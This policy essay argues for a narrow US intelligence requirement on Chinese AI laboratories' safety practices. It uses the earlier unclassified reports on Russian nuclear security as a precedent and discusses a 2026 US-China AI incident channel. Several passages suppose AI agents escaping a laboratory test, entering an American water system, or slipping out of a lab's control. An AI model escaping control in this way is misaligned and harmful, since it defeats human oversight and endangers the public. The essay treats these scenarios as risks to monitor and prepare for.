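It is hard to tell how much the reports influenced policy. Arms control specialists read them. Bleek's *Report Evaluates Russian Nuclear Weapons Security* summarised the 2002 edition for the Arms Control Association, and Arms Control Wonk's *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities* noted that the 2004 edition repeated the judgement about undetected smuggling. The obvious official use was to direct American aid. The 2002 report describes that aid in detail, including an Energy Department estimate that full security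 upgrades would cover 21% of Russia's weapons-usable material by the end of fiscal year 2001, but it does not show that any finding moved money from one site to another.

Congress removed the requirement in a January 2013 law, according to the US Code's *Additional annual reports from the Director of National Intelligence* (2013), which gives no reason. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that American involvement had improved the security of Russian nuclear material but that little was known about current conditions. Annual intelligence reports would probably have filled only part of that gap, because much of the earlier knowledge came from Americans who had visited the sites.

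A legal duty to write an unclassified report also doesn't guarantee that the public will see it promptly. A stamp on the surviving copy of the 2011 report shows that ODNI approved its release in April 2016, in a Freedom of Information Act case.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Several of the questions about Russia apply to AI with little change. The council worried about an insider with access to uranium, and an analyst today would worry about an engineer with access to model weights. ODNI asked whether the Russian regulator had real power, enough money and enough specialists, and an analyst could ask the same about any Chinese ministry that supervises AI. An equivalent of the open gate would be an access rule that engineers switch off because it slows their work.

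Evidence about AI safety would be much harder to get than evidence about nuclear safety. Analysts could estimate that Russia kept its weapons-usable material in more than 300 buildings at over 40 facilities. A careful inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but a model's weights can be copied without removing the original. Reactor designs also change slowly, and the finding about missing containment was true in both 2002 and 2011. Z.ai and Moonshot released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 a month apart, so an annual report on their safeguards could be out of date before it reached Congress.

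The greatest difference is access. Russia admitted American specialists because they brought money and equipment it needed, but still kept them out of the most sensitive places. Progress was slowest inside the nuclear weapons complex, which held most of the material a bomb-maker would want. Chinese AI companies have little reason to show American officials their security arrangements, because they compete with American companies and the US government restricts the chips they can buy and accuses them of theft.

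AI is easier to study than a Russian reactor in one respect, because CAISI can download and test an open-weight Chinese model.

The Russian reports are therefore a good precedent for asking about a rival's AI safety record, and for asking in neutral terms, but they give little reason to expect good answers.

### What has happened in the US-China dialogue?

The case for a similar requirement on AI is stronger now that the United States and China are discussing AI risk. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

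Trump and Xi agreed to the idea in Washington that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that the White House promised another exchange by November.

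Neither statement defined an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The definition matters because a channel limited to reports of cyberattacks would not carry a warning that a laboratory had lost control of a model inside its own data centre.

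On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda that would cover safety practice directly. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces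 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

The most specific result was an agreement, as Bessent described it to CNBC, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither account mentions a definition of an incident, a working channel or an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

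A public instruction already requires the Pentagon's steering committee to assess adversaries' doctrine for using AI, which would help US agencies check the military promise. But no public instruction clearly requires agencies to find out whether Chinese laboratories do what Chinese diplomats say about testing and accidents.

### Decisions that could depend on the answer

The incident channel is the most immediate reason to collect this intelligence. Suppose AI agents from a laboratory in Hangzhou enter the control system of an American water company, and a Chinese official uses the channel to say that the agents escaped during a test. The official might be telling the truth or covering up an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

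American analysts could judge the explanation much better if they already knew the laboratory. They would want to know whether its agents had escaped before, whether it kept records of what they did and how quickly it usually shut them down. If it had never run tests of the kind the official described, the story would look doubtful. Someone has to collect this background in advance, because the President might have only a few hours to decide how to respond.

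Silence on the channel would also be hard to interpret. The Chinese government can pass on only the incidents it learns about, and a company that fears punishment may hide an accident from it. If US agencies knew that Chinese laboratories routinely hid accidents, American officials would not take a month without reports as a sign that nothing had gone wrong. They could also ask Chinese negotiators to improve reporting within China before adding features to the channel.

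Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods raises a different problem, because some methods are riskier to share than others. A method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests is fairly safe to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is riskier, because the questions can show which steps are difficult. If Chinese laboratories already have an equivalent test, sharing the American one adds little risk. If they lack one and would use it, sharing could prevent a disaster. If they would ignore it and release the model anyway, the United States would take the risk and gain nothing. An official who knows only how capable the Chinese models are can't tell which of these is true.

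A mutual slowdown is the least likely of these decisions to arise soon, but a mistake about it would have the greatest consequences. After the Shenzhen summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks doing so would help China catch up, Sedensky reported. His argument depends on Chinese developers continuing their work, and intelligence could help to test whether they would. Analysts could find out whether any Chinese laboratory has stopped a project for safety reasons, who decided to stop it and whether the government supported the decision.

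Such evidence would have limits. A company that delayed one model for three months has shown that it will give up some sales, but it might not give up a chance to overtake America. Washington would also need to check that Chinese training had stopped, which would depend more on information about data centres, chips and electricity than on a company's safety record. The record would be most useful for deciding which promises are worth checking.

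### The case against

The DNI may already have issued a secret requirement on foreign AI safety. Few people have publicly debated a requirement this specific, but several people have taken positions in related disputes that count against it.

One objection is that effort spent recruiting a source to report on a release committee could have gone to recruiting one to report on missiles. This will matter most to people who want a smaller ODNI, as Gabbard did when she was DNI. The best reply is that collection on capabilities would already produce some of the evidence, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests. The Russian requirement called for one report a year, and a similar report on AI would not need a large new staff. But the rest of the evidence would usually need its own sources, so the resources required would not be negligible.

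Reading companies' technical reports is the right place to start. Guest's example of DeepSeek, which open sources had spotted early, supports a sceptic's doubt that spies should look for what companies publish. But a published safety policy is a claim by an interested party, and the case of the general with the mushroom pickers shows that such claims can be unreliable. Secret collection is most useful for checking the few public claims on which an American decision depends. Sometimes there is no claim to check, as with GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai published nothing about its own safeguard tests.

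A harder objection is that the findings might change nothing, and the Center for a New American Security made a related complaint about the AI Action Plan. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to keep American laboratories ahead, according to AsiaOne. If that is the policy regardless of what Chinese laboratories do, a report on their precautions will not change it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported.

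This objection is strong against a requirement that exists only to prepare for a treaty. It is weaker against one tied to the incident channel, because the two governments have already agreed to establish the channel and American officials will have to interpret what arrives through it. The objection still suggests dropping any question that nobody can connect to a decision.

Officials may also distort the answers. The Decoder suspected CAISI of a political agenda in measuring China's progress, and judgements about safety leave more room for bias than test scores do. An administration that wanted an agreement with China could exaggerate how careful Chinese developers are. Clayton's double role creates a temptation to understate it.

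The Russian reports offer a partial answer. The National Intelligence Council criticised Russian security but also wrote that press reports generally overstated the importance of stolen material, so its analysts were willing to say a danger was smaller than reported. Congress had worded its request neutrally, asking about the reliability of Russian systems, and outsiders could compare one edition with the next. Neutral wording and an unclassified version would give analysts of AI some of the same protection. Without a requirement, officials would still make claims about how careful China is, and there would be less evidence to contradict them.

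The most serious objection is that spying on safety researchers could end useful exchanges. A Chinese scientist who discusses testing methods with Americans already takes some risk. If the Chinese authorities believed the CIA was recruiting at such meetings, they might forbid their scientists to attend or prosecute one who had. The Russian experience gives this fear some support, since the council said Americans lacked direct access to sensitive materials because of Russian security concerns.

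On the other hand, American specialists worked in Russia for years while US intelligence published critical reports on Russian sites. This suggests that a government can tolerate open criticism of its safety record, though it is weaker evidence of how that government would react to a spy among the specialists. Top-level US-China talks have also survived an espionage dispute. China called recent spying allegations connected with the American chip company Nvidia groundless, The Straits Times reports, and Bessent said they did not come up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But presidents are much better protected than scientists. The best response is to keep intelligence collection out of the exchanges and use other routes, even if this means losing some promising sources.

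On balance, a narrow requirement seems worth having, mainly because ignorance in an incident could lead the United States to treat an accident as an attack or an attack as an accident. A broad order to study everything about Chinese AI safety would be much harder to defend, because it would take collectors from other work and increase the risk to researchers without improving any particular decision.

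### A sample requirement

A short requirement could read:

> For each foreign company or government laboratory that can train a frontier model, find out what it and its government do to prevent the model from causing mass harm. Cover tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights, the handling of incidents, and decisions to delay or stop. Report good practice as fully as bad practice, whether or not it threatens the United States. Explain how each laboratory looks for accidents before comparing laboratories by how many they have had. Do not use safety exchanges or the incident channel to recruit sources.

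Collectors would then need narrower questions, each linked to a decision:

| Part of the posture | Question | Decision it would inform | Possible contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Which dangers did the developer test for, and who saw the results before release? | Which testing methods to share with China | CIA; Energy Department for nuclear dangers; CAISI for technical advice |
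| Safeguards | What protects the developer's own service, and what remains when someone downloads the model? | Whether to warn American users and allies | CAISI for open-weight models; NSA for closed ones |
| Security of weights | Who can copy the weights, and has anybody done so? | Whether to warn the developer's government, and whether to prepare for terrorists using the model | NSA and CIA |
| Incident handling | How does the laboratory detect an escape, and how soon does it tell its government? | Whether to believe a message on the incident channel | CIA, NSA and the State Department's intelligence bureau |
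| Decisions to delay or stop | Has the developer held back a model, who decided, and why? | Whether to rely on a promised slowdown | CIA for inside accounts; National Intelligence Council for the overall judgement |

In answering the question about weights, the NSA might learn that hundreds of employees could copy a dangerous Chinese model. Warning Beijing might prevent terrorists from stealing the model, but it might also reveal how the NSA knew and end its access. The requirement can make sure that someone notices the problem, but senior officials would still have to decide whether to warn Beijing.

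If the DNI could choose only one row, it should probably be incident handling, because the channel could be needed at any time and an analyst cannot reconstruct a laboratory's history of accidents at short notice. Intelligence on delays would come last for now because no slowdown is under negotiation, although it takes years to find sources who can explain such decisions.

The DNI could issue the requirement without waiting for Congress if it served a priority in the NIPF. Congress could go further by adapting its 1998 wording on Russia to ask for an annual report on the reliability of safety systems at foreign AI laboratories. It should also ask for an update after any major incident. An unclassified version of the report could help American companies and allied governments, but it would have to omit anything that might identify a source inside a laboratory.
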